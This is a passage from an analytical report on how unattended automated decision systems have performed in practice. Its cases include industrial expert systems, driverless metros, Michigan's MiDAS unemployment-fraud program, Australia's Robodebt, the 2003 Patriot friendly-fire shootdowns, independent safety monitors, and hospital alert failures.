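Autoland is now common, but its record of real-world use is growing slowly. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the King Air's landing was still the only recorded real-world activation. Installing the system in more aircraft doesn't add to the evidence until somebody needs it. The long period without another recorded activation does suggest that Autoland rarely takes over without cause, although a pilot who quickly cancels a false activation may not report it.

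### A computer center on weekends

Some industrial expert systems are called on every hour, so they could build up a record much faster. In the 1980s IBM developed YES/MVS, a rule-based system for operating large computers that ran IBM's MVS operating system. General Motors used the second version to build Expert Operator, a program for a research computing center. Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues reported in *Expert Operator* (1989) that the program ran unattended on weekends and at other times outside normal shifts.

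The center's computers produced more than 60,000 operator messages a day. General Motors had first written short programs that each responded to a particular message. These could handle simple tasks, but not problems that took several steps or depended on the state of the whole center. Expert Operator therefore kept a central record of that state. When it requested new information, it marked the affected data as invalid until the reply arrived, and a rule fired if the reply took unusually long. The Remote Agent had no comparable way to refresh its record of the ion engine after a message got lost.

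When Expert Operator detected a problem, it ranked the possible solutions by the severity of the problem they were meant for, then by expected effectiveness, then by how little they would disrupt the computers. In one routine task, it checked a queue every three minutes and deleted any job that had been stuck there for more than a minute.

New rules began in an advisory mode, only suggesting commands to the operator. This gave staff a chance to find bad rules before they could do damage, although the problems on a weekend would have differed from those during a weekday shift. Within a few months, most of the rules were issuing commands directly.

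Chekaluk and colleagues concluded that Expert Operator had made the computers more reliable and reduced the operators' work. But they gave no figures for uptime, wrong actions or how often staff had to intervene, and said such benefits were hard to measure. Mistakes were also relatively easy to correct, because if a rule deleted the wrong job, its owner could usually submit it again after the weekend.

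### Physics experiments with fewer experts

Two particle physics experiments, ALEPH at the CERN laboratory near Geneva and ZEUS at the DESY laboratory in Hamburg, used expert systems to reduce the expertise that shift crews needed. Mato's *Application of Expert Systems in High Energy Physics* describes DEXPERT, a program that used about 250 rules to restore ALEPH's data recording after errors. Other equipment detected each error and stopped the recording. DEXPERT then diagnosed the problem just well enough to choose a remedy, carried it out and restarted the recording.

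DEXPERT could handle 90 to 95 percent of the possible errors and passed the rest to the crew. It let ALEPH run with two people in the control room, neither of them an expert on the recording system. Because recording had already stopped, a failed recovery usually meant only lost time and data.

The 90 to 95 percent measures how much work DEXPERT saved. Its dangerous failure rate is unknown, because Mato does not say how often it applied the wrong remedy. DEXPERT left 500 to 1,000 cases in 10,000 to people, far more than the 5 failures in 10,000 demands allowed for the rule base at the unattended water works. However, the two rates are not directly comparable, because handing over a hard case is much safer than acting wrongly on it.

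As crews came to rely on DEXPERT, they knew less about the recording system and were increasingly unprepared for the hardest problems, which were left to them. Only programmers who knew OPS5, the language of its rules, could keep the program up to date.

ZEUS built a much larger system, ZEX, with more than 1,500 rules. It monitored more of the experiment and diagnosed problems, but operators still had to do the repairs by hand. ZEX entered service in 1996, and ZEUS decided to switch it off in 1998 because licenses and staff cost more than the system was worth.

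Mato blames the technology less than the culture of large collaborations, whose members move on and distrust new computing methods. This is only partly convincing, since Mato also describes DEXPERT's language as complicated and hard to debug. ALEPH's staff automated the response to power-supply failures with an ordinary FORTRAN program, much as Rushby and Crow had replaced most of an astronaut's fault handler with a short BASIC program. The smaller system lasted longer because it did a narrow job from start to finish.

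### Cement kilns

Cement kilns, long rotating furnaces that heat limestone and clay to about 1,450 °C, were one of the first industrial uses of fuzzy rules. The Danish company F.L. Smidth introduced this kind of control around 1980. It suited kilns because skilled operators could run them by judgment, while engineers struggled to describe the process in equations. A textbook for operators already listed 27 situations, one for each combination of three readings that could each be low, normal or high, so a reviewer could check a rule for every situation.

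Kiln controllers adjust fuel, air and speed in small steps, while operators in a control room handle start-ups and unusual conditions. A hot kiln cannot be made safe quickly. If it stops turning, its steel shell can bend under its own weight, so plants keep a backup drive to turn it slowly. Separate safety devices guard against dangerous gases. The fuzzy rules therefore manage steady production, and other equipment prevents most serious accidents.

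Suppliers often measure success by the share of a kiln's running time that operators leave the controller on. This figure can mislead anyone who wants to remove the operators. If it were 90 percent, people would still be running the kiln for an average of 2.4 hours a day, probably the most difficult hours. A high share shows that operators find the controller useful in normal conditions. To judge whether the kiln could run unattended, an assessor would need to know why operators switched the controller off and what would have happened if they had left it on.

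### Driverless metros

Driverless metros have a far larger record than any of these systems, but they are not expert systems. Their safety equipment follows fixed logic that engineers can specify completely. Each train may travel only as far as a certain point, and a computer applies the brakes if the train is going too fast to stop before that point. For line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, engineers used mathematical proof to verify about 86,000 lines of safety-critical code.

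The environment is just as important. Trains run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences, and many stations have doors along the platform edge. The tracks do not cross roads, and there are few pedestrians to detect. A train that loses contact with the control system can normally stop where it is, although passengers may then need help to get out of a tunnel.

By 2018, train lines that could run without staff on board covered more than 1,000 kilometers in 42 cities. Riyadh added a 176-kilometer network between December 2024 and January 2025. Staff in control centers watch these lines, answer passengers' calls and send help, but they often cannot react fast enough to prevent a collision, so the control system makes braking decisions unattended.

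Serious accidents on driverless railways seem to be rare. In Yokohama in 2019, a driverless train left a terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring more than a dozen passengers. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors, so they stayed in their previous setting. The system had a safe state, but its designers had not made it enter that state when the signal was lost. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train under manual control collided with an automatic one, injuring more than 200 people. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after being trapped by a platform door on a driverless line.

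Calculating a failure rate from these accidents would also require the number of trips and a consistent definition of an accident. Even a low rate would not prove that removing drivers made the lines safer, because driverless lines tend to be new, and platform doors and modern signals also prevent accidents on lines with drivers. The record does show that machines can make safety-critical decisions unattended for decades when engineers can specify the logic completely and keep most unexpected hazards off the track. Engineers can do neither for a rule base that must interpret muddy water, a sick patient or an unfamiliar fault.

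## The record in automated decisions about benefits

Laws set out who may receive unemployment benefits, so an agency might expect to write rules for its decisions that are as complete as those for a metro's brakes. Michigan's unemployment agency tried this with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost about $47 million and began operating on October 1, 2013. Until August 2015, the program could find a claimant guilty of fraud, set a penalty and start collecting the money without anyone looking at the case. The agency later reviewed tens of thousands of these findings, including many that involved its staff in some way.

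MiDAS followed logic trees, which are fixed sequences of if-then choices, so it was probably ordinary software by the strict definition. Its record is still useful evidence about expert systems, because most of its known errors came from wrong rules and missing facts.

### From a mismatch to a debt

The most detailed account comes from a ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. A typical case went as follows:

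1. The program compared employers' wage reports with benefit records. If an employer had paid someone in the same quarter in which that person drew benefits, it flagged the case.
2. If the employer had not broken the wages down by week, the program divided the quarter's total equally among the 13 weeks.
3. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, which asked whether they had intentionally given false information and why they thought they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 days by mail.
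4. If no reply arrived in time, the program recorded a finding of intentional fraud. It did the same if the claimant chose any of three listed reasons, one of which was "I needed the money", even if the claimant had denied giving false information.
5. It demanded repayment of the benefits with interest of 1 percent a month. It added a penalty of twice the overpayment if that was under $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise.
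6. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the program sent a demand for payment and then arranged to intercept tax refunds. If that was not enough, the agency took part of the person's wages.

One of the five, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and a penalty of $28,380.

Under Michigan law, fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation, but MiDAS could not determine intent. It treated silence as a sign of guilt, much as Garmin's Autoland treats a pilot's silence as a sign of incapacity. Silence is weaker evidence for a claimant, who may have moved house, than for a pilot, who is sitting in front of the button. Autoland also has to act quickly, but MiDAS was reviewing claims up to six years old, so leaving a case open until an employee had reached the claimant would have been easy and safe.

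### Averaged wages and missing facts

Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* gives an example of the averaging rule. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015, lost his job in early February and claimed benefits. The agency divided his earnings by 13 and concluded he had made $723.62 in every week of the quarter, including the weeks after he lost his job.

Averaging gives the right weekly figure only if someone earns about the same amount every week. People usually claim unemployment benefits because their earnings have stopped, so the rule was least accurate for the people the agency applied it to. Verification would not have exposed this problem, because the program divided correctly and followed its specification. The court saw no inherent problem in using averages to investigate an overpayment, but it considered a fraud finding based only on averages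 "neither fair nor impartial".

Lawyers for the claimants said another rule was to accept the employer's account when it differed from the worker's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit a cleaning job, and the agency demanded more than $13,000. The employer testified about six years later that she had relied on what two other workers told her. By then, a sheriff's office had refused to hire Colvin because of the fraud finding and the debt.

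The program also lacked facts that claimants had supplied. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes appeal decisions by administrative judges. One claimant had correctly reported quitting his job less than two months before MiDAS started, but the program evidently did not have his report. Another had faxed his form, but MiDAS could not read faxes that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. In both cases the program treated the missing record as if the claimant had said nothing, just as some inference engines treat a missing fact as false.

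### What the reviews found

The first review, in 2016, covered 22,427 automatic findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of them turned out not to be fraud. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then reviewed cases in which staff had taken part. It published interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

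| Group | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Automatic, final count | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Referred to an investigator, final count | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The often-quoted 93 percent therefore describes only the first batch. If the final count includes all of that batch, reviewers reversed about 74 percent of the remaining automatic findings.

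Some claimants still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Reviewers also overturned every finding based on a missing reply, and findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so some people who had cheated probably benefited. The figures are best read as the share of findings that the agency could not support with evidence. They leave out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

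These figures also don't measure how likely MiDAS was to mishandle a claim, because they cover only people it had already accused. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in Daily Press' *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns*, points out that real fraud is uncommon, which makes false accusations hard to avoid. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent, and a program catches 90 percent of the frauds but also accuses 5 percent of the honest claimants. It makes 900 correct accusations and 4,950 false ones. The agency could truthfully report that the program treats 95 percent of honest claimants correctly, even though about 85 percent of its accusations are false.

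### Automatic findings and findings with staff

In the final count, the reversal rate was 85 percent for automatic findings and 44 percent for those referred to an investigator. Human review may not explain the whole difference, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. The U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the fraud findings it examined were automatic because the claimant had not returned the questionnaire. Reviewers later overturned all findings of that kind, so the automatic group probably contained many more findings that were certain to be overturned.

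The boundary between the groups is also unclear, because either an employee or the program could carry out almost any stage of a case. For one claimant, Hyon Pak, an employee typed in answers he had given two years earlier and opened the file. About four hours later, the program closed it with a finding of fraud. One agency employee testified that she saw no evidence of an automatic decision in his case, and another swore that she had decided it herself. The agency once estimated that 14.8 percent of all the findings might have been fully automatic, but it finally counted 64 percent of the reviewed cases as such.

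Involving staff did little to counter the faulty rule, because the employees who decided cases used the same logic trees. In the interim review, 72 percent of the reversals in the staff group were due to averaged wages. Without the averaging, reviewers would have reversed about 1,900 of the 14,454 findings, or 13 percent, assuming no other reason for reversal applied to those cases. In another 15 percent of the reversals, reviewers reached the claimant and learned something new, which the original staff might also have done with a phone call.

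Findings with some human involvement held up better than fully automated ones, and the people may well account for part of the difference. But an employee who applies the program's rule to the program's data adds little independent protection, much like the water-works operator who sees only the rule base's display.

### Why the errors lasted 22 months

The program's output did not distinguish false findings from true ones, since both produced the same notices and the same kind of debt. The agency's director later testified that apart from an occasional hiccup "it did what we thought it was to do", according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's summary judgment opinion in the claimants' suit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. Consultants' reports from 2014 mostly praised the system's efficiency but also mentioned trouble with data from the old computer.

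Claimants were best placed to spot a mistake but often did not know about it. Those who had chosen electronic contact received an email that told them to check their online account but did not mention fraud, and many had stopped using the account when their benefits ended. When letters came back as undeliverable, the program kept sending mail to the same address. The state auditor found that about 90 percent of more than 260,000 phone calls in one month of 2014 went unanswered. MiDAS treated claimants who had not seen its messages the same way as those who ignored messages they could have read. Some claimants did ignore them. Someone checked Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the finding, and she admitted to deleting the agency's emails.

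Only about 7 percent of the fraud findings were resolved on appeal. An unattended system's log has to include its failures, but the agency had no routine way of finding them other than appeals, so most went unrecorded. The appeals did give early warnings. In April 2014, more than a year before the agency stopped automatic findings, a judge attributed one false finding to a "glitch" in MiDAS. FOX 17 (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, although it had started to grow before MiDAS went live and included other disputes.

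Meanwhile, the growth of the state's fund for penalties and interest made the program look successful, although such a fund also grows when the agency penalizes more honest people. Michigan Public's *State review* reports that the fund grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016.

An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud, but his superiors did not act on his advice. The director switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. Claimants had sued the agency four months earlier.

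### Settlements and current practice

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled that suit in 2017. Its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes the agency's commitments to send fraud findings by post as well as email, obtain wage records it could match to particular weeks, and delay collection during appeals. Trained staff had already taken over all fraud decisions. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and the legislature cut the maximum penalty from 400 to 100 percent of the overpayment.

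In a separate case, *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their right to due process, which includes fair notice and a hearing. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024 (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In the suit by Cahoo and others, a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that two agency supervisors were immune, but it did not decide whether the questionnaires and notices were unconstitutional (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

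These remedies did not reach everyone. Kohl says in *Automated Stategraft*, a law professor's account, that the agency still treated findings as final if the claimant had missed the 30-day deadline, and that some people were still losing wages as a result.

Michigan replaced MiDAS on November 9, 2026. Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state wants the new system to automate standard procedures so that staff can spend more time on complex claims. Another Michigan department now uses a language-model tool to check food-benefit cases for errors before payment, and staff are responsible for every decision. New federal rules charge states according to their payment error rate, which gives the department a financial reason to use the tool. According to the Daily Press, that rate does not count wrongful rejections as errors, so a program could lower its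 error rate while turning away people who qualify.

### Australia's Robodebt

Australia used a similar averaging rule on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the government compared the annual income people reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income they reported to the benefits agency. If the two figures disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or other proof, the system spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and drew benefits for the other half would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits.

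A Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had unlawfully raised about A$1.73 billion in debts against some 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". It also found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not comply with the law.

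Robodebt generally raised debts against people without accusing them of fraud, so its penalties were much lower than Michigan's. In both places, though, the agency made claimants disprove a figure it had no good reason to believe, sometimes by finding payslips from years earlier.

### Was bad policy to blame?

Defenders of automation can argue that these were failures of policy, and that the computers did what they were programmed to do. There is a lot of truth in this. The company that built MiDAS said the system worked as the state intended. A contractor had recommended automation partly because employees thought fraud findings were too punitive and were reluctant to make them. Clerks with calculators could also have applied the averaging rule, and Michigan's staff did apply it.

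The reply does not explain all the errors, since no policy required MiDAS to lose records or ignore faxes. It also treats the rules as separate from the system, but in a rule-based program the rules are most of what an assessor has to judge. If a water works' system poisons the town because an engineer wrote the wrong chlorine limit into its rules, the system has failed, even though its inference engine applied the limit correctly.

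Automation also let the agency apply a bad policy to many more cases. Kohl notes that MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the previous two decades. Reluctant employees would have slowed the policy down, and some would have asked why so many ordinary people seemed to be criminals. The agency had treated that reluctance as a defect and removed it without adding another check.

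Such a check would have taken little work. The water works needed 6,000 demands without a failure because its tolerable failure rate was so low, but a very high error rate shows up in a small sample. If a proper review would overturn 85 percent of automatic findings, the chance that it would uphold all of five chosen at random is 0.15⁵, or less than 1 in 10,000. An employee could have telephoned the five claimants and their employers in the first week. The employee would have had to gather new evidence, however, because rerunning the logic trees would only have confirmed all five findings.

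## What must take over the supervisor's work

When Michigan automated its fraud findings, it lost whatever checking its reluctant employees had done. Before removing a supervisor, the owners of an expert system need a list of what that person does, including work that isn't in the job description. Supervisors have at least four jobs.

| Supervisor's job | What can take it over | What remains undone |
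|---|---|---|
| Notices an unfamiliar situation | Range checks on inputs, a model of the process, a stop when no rule applies | Dangers that no sensor measures |
| Catches a wrong action | An independent monitor with fixed limits | Actions that are wrong but within the limits |
| Handles a breakdown | Spare equipment, a basic backup controller, a safe state | Repairs, and improvising when the backup fails too |
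| Reports faults and has the rules corrected | Logs, automatic counts of how often rules fire, scheduled reviews | Deciding what the correct rule is |

How much the gaps in the last column matter depends partly on how well a supervisor would have filled them.

### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks and the least practice at them. Designers automate whatever they can specify and give the operator the rest. The operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal running, even though they may not have controlled the plant by hand for months.

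Bainbridge describes how this happens in a process plant. A practiced operator can move the plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, and then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from the last correction. Knowledge of how the plant works fades too, because people recall best what they use often. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

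Simply watching the computer is not much easier. A computer can apply fully specified rules faster than a person can check them, so the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it is unclear why the person's opinion should override the computer's. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pump at a waterworks is wearing out, the controller may run it faster to keep the flow steady, and the flow reading will look normal until the pump can go no faster.

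Bainbridge's remedies include alarms, regular practice by hand or in a simulator, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response can be fast enough. If nobody can make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. Crews at the ALEPH experiment fit this argument because they knew less about the recording system as they came to rely on DEXPERT.

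### Measurements of watching and taking over

Bainbridge's paper is mainly an argument, and experimental evidence supports some parts of it better than others. Citing Norman Mackworth's research, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later one, a clear decline, though they still caught nearly three-quarters of them.

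On the other hand, Mackworth's signals came 24 times an hour. People do worse when signals are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. The operator of the water works would be watching for an event that happens 20 times a year.

People miss more of an automatic system's failures when they have other duties. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automatic system watched the engines and occasionally missed a fault. People caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82 percent when it varied. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The conventional assumption that a plant operator succeeds nine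 times in ten applies to someone responding to an alarm. These results don't justify extending it to someone who is also doing other work and has to notice the problem unaided.

People also need time to take over. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between 2 and 26 seconds. At 100 kilometers an hour, a car travels about 720 meters in 26 seconds. Drivers would presumably respond faster in an emergency, but a designer who relies on a takeover has to allow for slow drivers.

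The evidence on lost skills is mixed. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying a little rusty but mostly intact. The pilots had more trouble recognizing failed instruments and keeping track of their position without a map display. So Bainbridge may have been too pessimistic about manual skill, at least among pilots, but right about diagnosis, which is most of what the supervisor of an expert system has to do.

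### Friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

The Patriot, an American air and missile defense system, classifies targets by comparing their radar tracks with stored criteria such as speed and flight path. Its crew can approve each launch or let it fire automatically. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes on radars. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, so it did not answer the battery's electronic challenge.

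A British military inquiry found that the criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq might have. The crew had trained to recognize threats, but not false alarms. Some of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of aircraft in the area. The inquiry thought that if the crew had held their fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

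Ten days later, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its missiles shot down the aircraft, killing the pilot. According to later accounts, an officer ordered a crew to ready its launchers, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, noted in a review that the crews had learned to trust the software. Patriots successfully engaged nine Iraqi missiles in the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Almost everything on the radar was friendly, so even a very low rate of misclassification could produce a large share of false targets, as with fraud accusations when fraud is rare. Adding the two losses to the nine successes gives 11 engagements, 2 of them against friendly aircraft.

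In both cases, people were present and had the authority to prevent the launch. They provided little protection because they had seconds to decide and had to rely mainly on the system's own classification. An assessor should therefore ask what a supervisor can see, and how long they have to decide, before counting them as a safeguard.

### Rescues that leave no record

The case against supervisors relies heavily on accident reports, which are written about occasions when nobody prevented the accident. If other Patriot crews held their fire on false targets in 2003, the casualty figures would not show it.

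Human supervisors have made some well-known rescues when automated systems failed. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported an apparent launch of five American missiles as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more, a reason no sensor could have supplied. In 2008 one faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false readings to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down. The dives injured more than 100 people, but the pilots regained control and landed at a remote airfield.

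Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA (2019) tried to estimate how often flight crews keep malfunctions from causing accidents. Airlines made about 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016. Observers on routine flights had found that crews dealt with an equipment malfunction on about 20 percent of them, which implies about 49 million malfunctions over the period. Human error contributed to roughly 310 accidents in those years, so crews managed about 157,000 malfunctions for each such accident.

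Many of the malfunctions were minor, and a machine could have handled some of the others, so the figure does not mean that pilots saved 49 million aircraft. But the familiar statistic that human error contributes to most accidents does not measure how many accidents people prevent. An owner who relies on it may remove a safeguard without knowing how effective it was.

Before the owners of a water works decide whether to run it unattended, they can measure what its operators do. For a year, the operators could record every time they override the rule base, adjust something it neglected or telephone someone for information. Engineers could then replay each case in a simulator without the intervention. Twenty demands on the operators in a year would be too few to establish a rate, but the record would show which of their jobs something else must take over.

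### A simple checker over a complex controller

An independent monitor can take over part of the job of catching wrong actions. This separate, simpler device checks the system's actions and overrides or stops the system when a limit is crossed. One well-known form is the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) explains that this design lets an unverified but capable controller run the process until it approaches the edge of safe operation, and then a decision module switches to a verified fallback.

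Suppose the water works has a tank that must not overflow. The monitor could work like this:

1. The rule base proposes an action, such as keeping the inlet pump on.
2. The checker reads the tank level from its own sensor. It works out whether the backup could still prevent an overflow if the pump ran until the next check.
3. If it could, the checker lets the action through.
4. If not, the checker blocks the action and gives control to the backup, which stops the pump and closes the inlet valve.
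5. The backup keeps control until a stated condition holds, for example that the level has fallen by half a meter and a person has found the cause.

The limit has to leave the backup enough time, because even a checker that works correctly can't prevent an overflow if it switches to the backup too late. Suppose the tank overflows at 4.00 meters, the level can rise 2 centimeters a minute, the checker looks once a minute and the valve takes five minutes to close. The sensor may also read 3 centimeters too low. In the worst case, the level rises 12 centimeters in the six minutes between the last check that let the pump run and the valve closing. The checker must therefore switch when the sensor reads 4.00 − 0.12 − 0.03 = 3.85 meters.

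With this arrangement, engineers have much less to prove. To show that the tank will not overflow, they need to verify the comparison, the sensor, the pump switch and the valve, but not the hundreds of rules that decide when to pump.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar design for a robot that inspects a room containing radioactive material. An ordinary control system drives the robot, and a separate program checks its behavior against safety properties and corrects violations. The engineers verify the second program with formal methods. They assume, among other things, that the map of inspection points is accurate and that radiation levels stay steady while the robot is inside, so the proof would be weaker if someone moved a container.

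Monitors have also caught faults that engineers deliberately introduced in tests. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes such tests on a robotic arm for capturing space debris, which had 20 requirements, including ones for choosing a grasping point and limiting the force. But hardware limits affected some requirements that the arm had seemed to meet in simulation, so a monitor also needs testing on the physical machine.

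A rule base can itself do the checking. In GURU, a commercial system for engineering and operations, learned models propose actions and a rules engine checks each consequential one against hard limits. Grosvenor and colleagues built the product, so they are not neutral judges of it, but the division of work is sensible because a few rules that only forbid actions are much easier to verify than a large set that has to choose the right one.

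### When the monitor does not help

The most basic problem is the lack of a state that is always safe. Stopping the inlet pump is safe while the tank holds a day's supply, but it may be the more dangerous choice if the tank is nearly empty and the town is fighting a large fire. The backup then has to keep the process going, so the backup is more complex and harder to verify.

The monitor and the rule base may also share a fault, such as a bad sensor that both read. A second copy of the rule base would be a poor monitor for the same reason. Grosvenor and colleagues point to experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where faults common to every copy are the main concern and a different design is the established defense. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that regulators at their workshop wanted tests to show that the safety system is independent of the AI.

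Limits can be wrong for the process as well as badly timed. A chlorine limit suitable for clear lake water may be too low for a muddy river. An action can also satisfy every limit and still be a mistake, such as a dose that is within the permitted range but too weak for the contamination in the water that night. Monitors enforce minimum standards of competence, so they do not catch most errors of judgment.

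A monitor can also stop the works needlessly. Suppose a noisy sensor gives one falsely high reading in 10,000. A monitor that checks it once a minute makes 1,440 checks a day, so it would cause a needless stop about once a week. Requiring three high readings in a row would almost eliminate these stops if the errors were independent, but it would delay a genuine stop by two minutes. In the tank example, the engineers would have to lower the switching level by 4 centimeters to compensate. If the needless stops continue, staff may eventually disconnect the monitor.

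Finally, the monitor can fail long before anyone needs it. Bainbridge asked who notices when the alarm system isn't working properly. With no operator, only a scheduled test can reveal the failure. If the monitor breaks on average once in ten years and is tested once a year, it will be out of action for about half a year in every ten, or 5 percent of the time. To keep this below the 1 percent that the water works assumed for its separate shut-off, someone would have to test it about every ten weeks, even without allowing for other kinds of failure.

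### One person for many machines

Breakdowns and unfamiliar cases are harder to hand to an automatic monitor, so many owners keep a human supervisor but have that person oversee several sites. The machines run by themselves and alert the supervisor when they detect a problem. The supervisor sees their readings and can give advice, change a setting or order a stop.

This works as long as requests are few and don't arrive together. Suppose 20 water works each ask for help once every ten hours on average, and each request takes about 15 minutes. The supervisor is then busy half the time (20 works × 0.1 requests per hour × 0.25 hours per request). If requests arrive at random and vary in length as in standard queueing models, each waits an average of 15 minutes before the supervisor starts on it. With 36 works, the supervisor is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait rises to two and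 a quarter hours.

Requests often arrive together because one event can affect many machines. On December 20, 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis, which rely mainly on machine learning, crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff. The requests piled up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. If one storm caused all 20 water works to request help at once, the last would wait almost five hours.

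The connection can also fail, so each machine must be able to respond safely on its own. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a mine-inspection drone that must retrace its path and land if it loses its signal or has another failure.

A remotely supervised system is still attended, even if no one is on site. A person judges the cases that are difficult for the machine, so the safety record reflects the work of both. Owners who cite that record as a reason to remove the person would be overlooking that the machine did not handle the hardest cases alone.

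### Rules that need constant revision

The supervisor's last job is getting faults corrected, which is easy to overlook because it happens outside the control room. XCON shows how much work this can take. Digital had used the program regularly since January 1980, when it was called R1 (McDermott, 1981). By 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or some 60 a week. It still performed satisfactorily, but it had become so hard to change that Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language designed for easier maintenance.

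Most of these changes were updates rather than repairs, because Digital kept altering its products and a rule that was right for last year's cabinet was wrong for this year's. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) found in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that some telephone equipment at AT&T changed almost as fast. Their main difficulty was that the product designers, not the people who maintained the rules, decided when changes came. Their system's language detected many contradictions automatically, but product experts still had to explain what had changed.

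A waterworks changes much more slowly than a computer catalog. But over ten years it will probably get new sensors and a new chemical supplier, and perhaps a new factory will open upstream. Somebody has to recognize that each of these changes affects the expert system's rules.

### Hospital alerts that went silent

Rules can also stop working when nobody meant to change them. Hospitals use large sets of rules to remind doctors about tests and treatments. Adam Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated how many alerts were missed or needless by fitting a trend to the alert counts from days when each rule worked and comparing it with the actual count.

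| Alert | Cause of the failure | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed, but the rule still looked for the old one | About 39 months | 9,774 alerts missed |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Someone added two conditions, apparently by accident, that were never true | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missed |
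| Reminders across the whole system | A software upgrade that was supposed to leave them unchanged | A few days | 859,182 needless alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | A separate drug-classification service failed after a restart | 19 days | 69,592 needless alerts |

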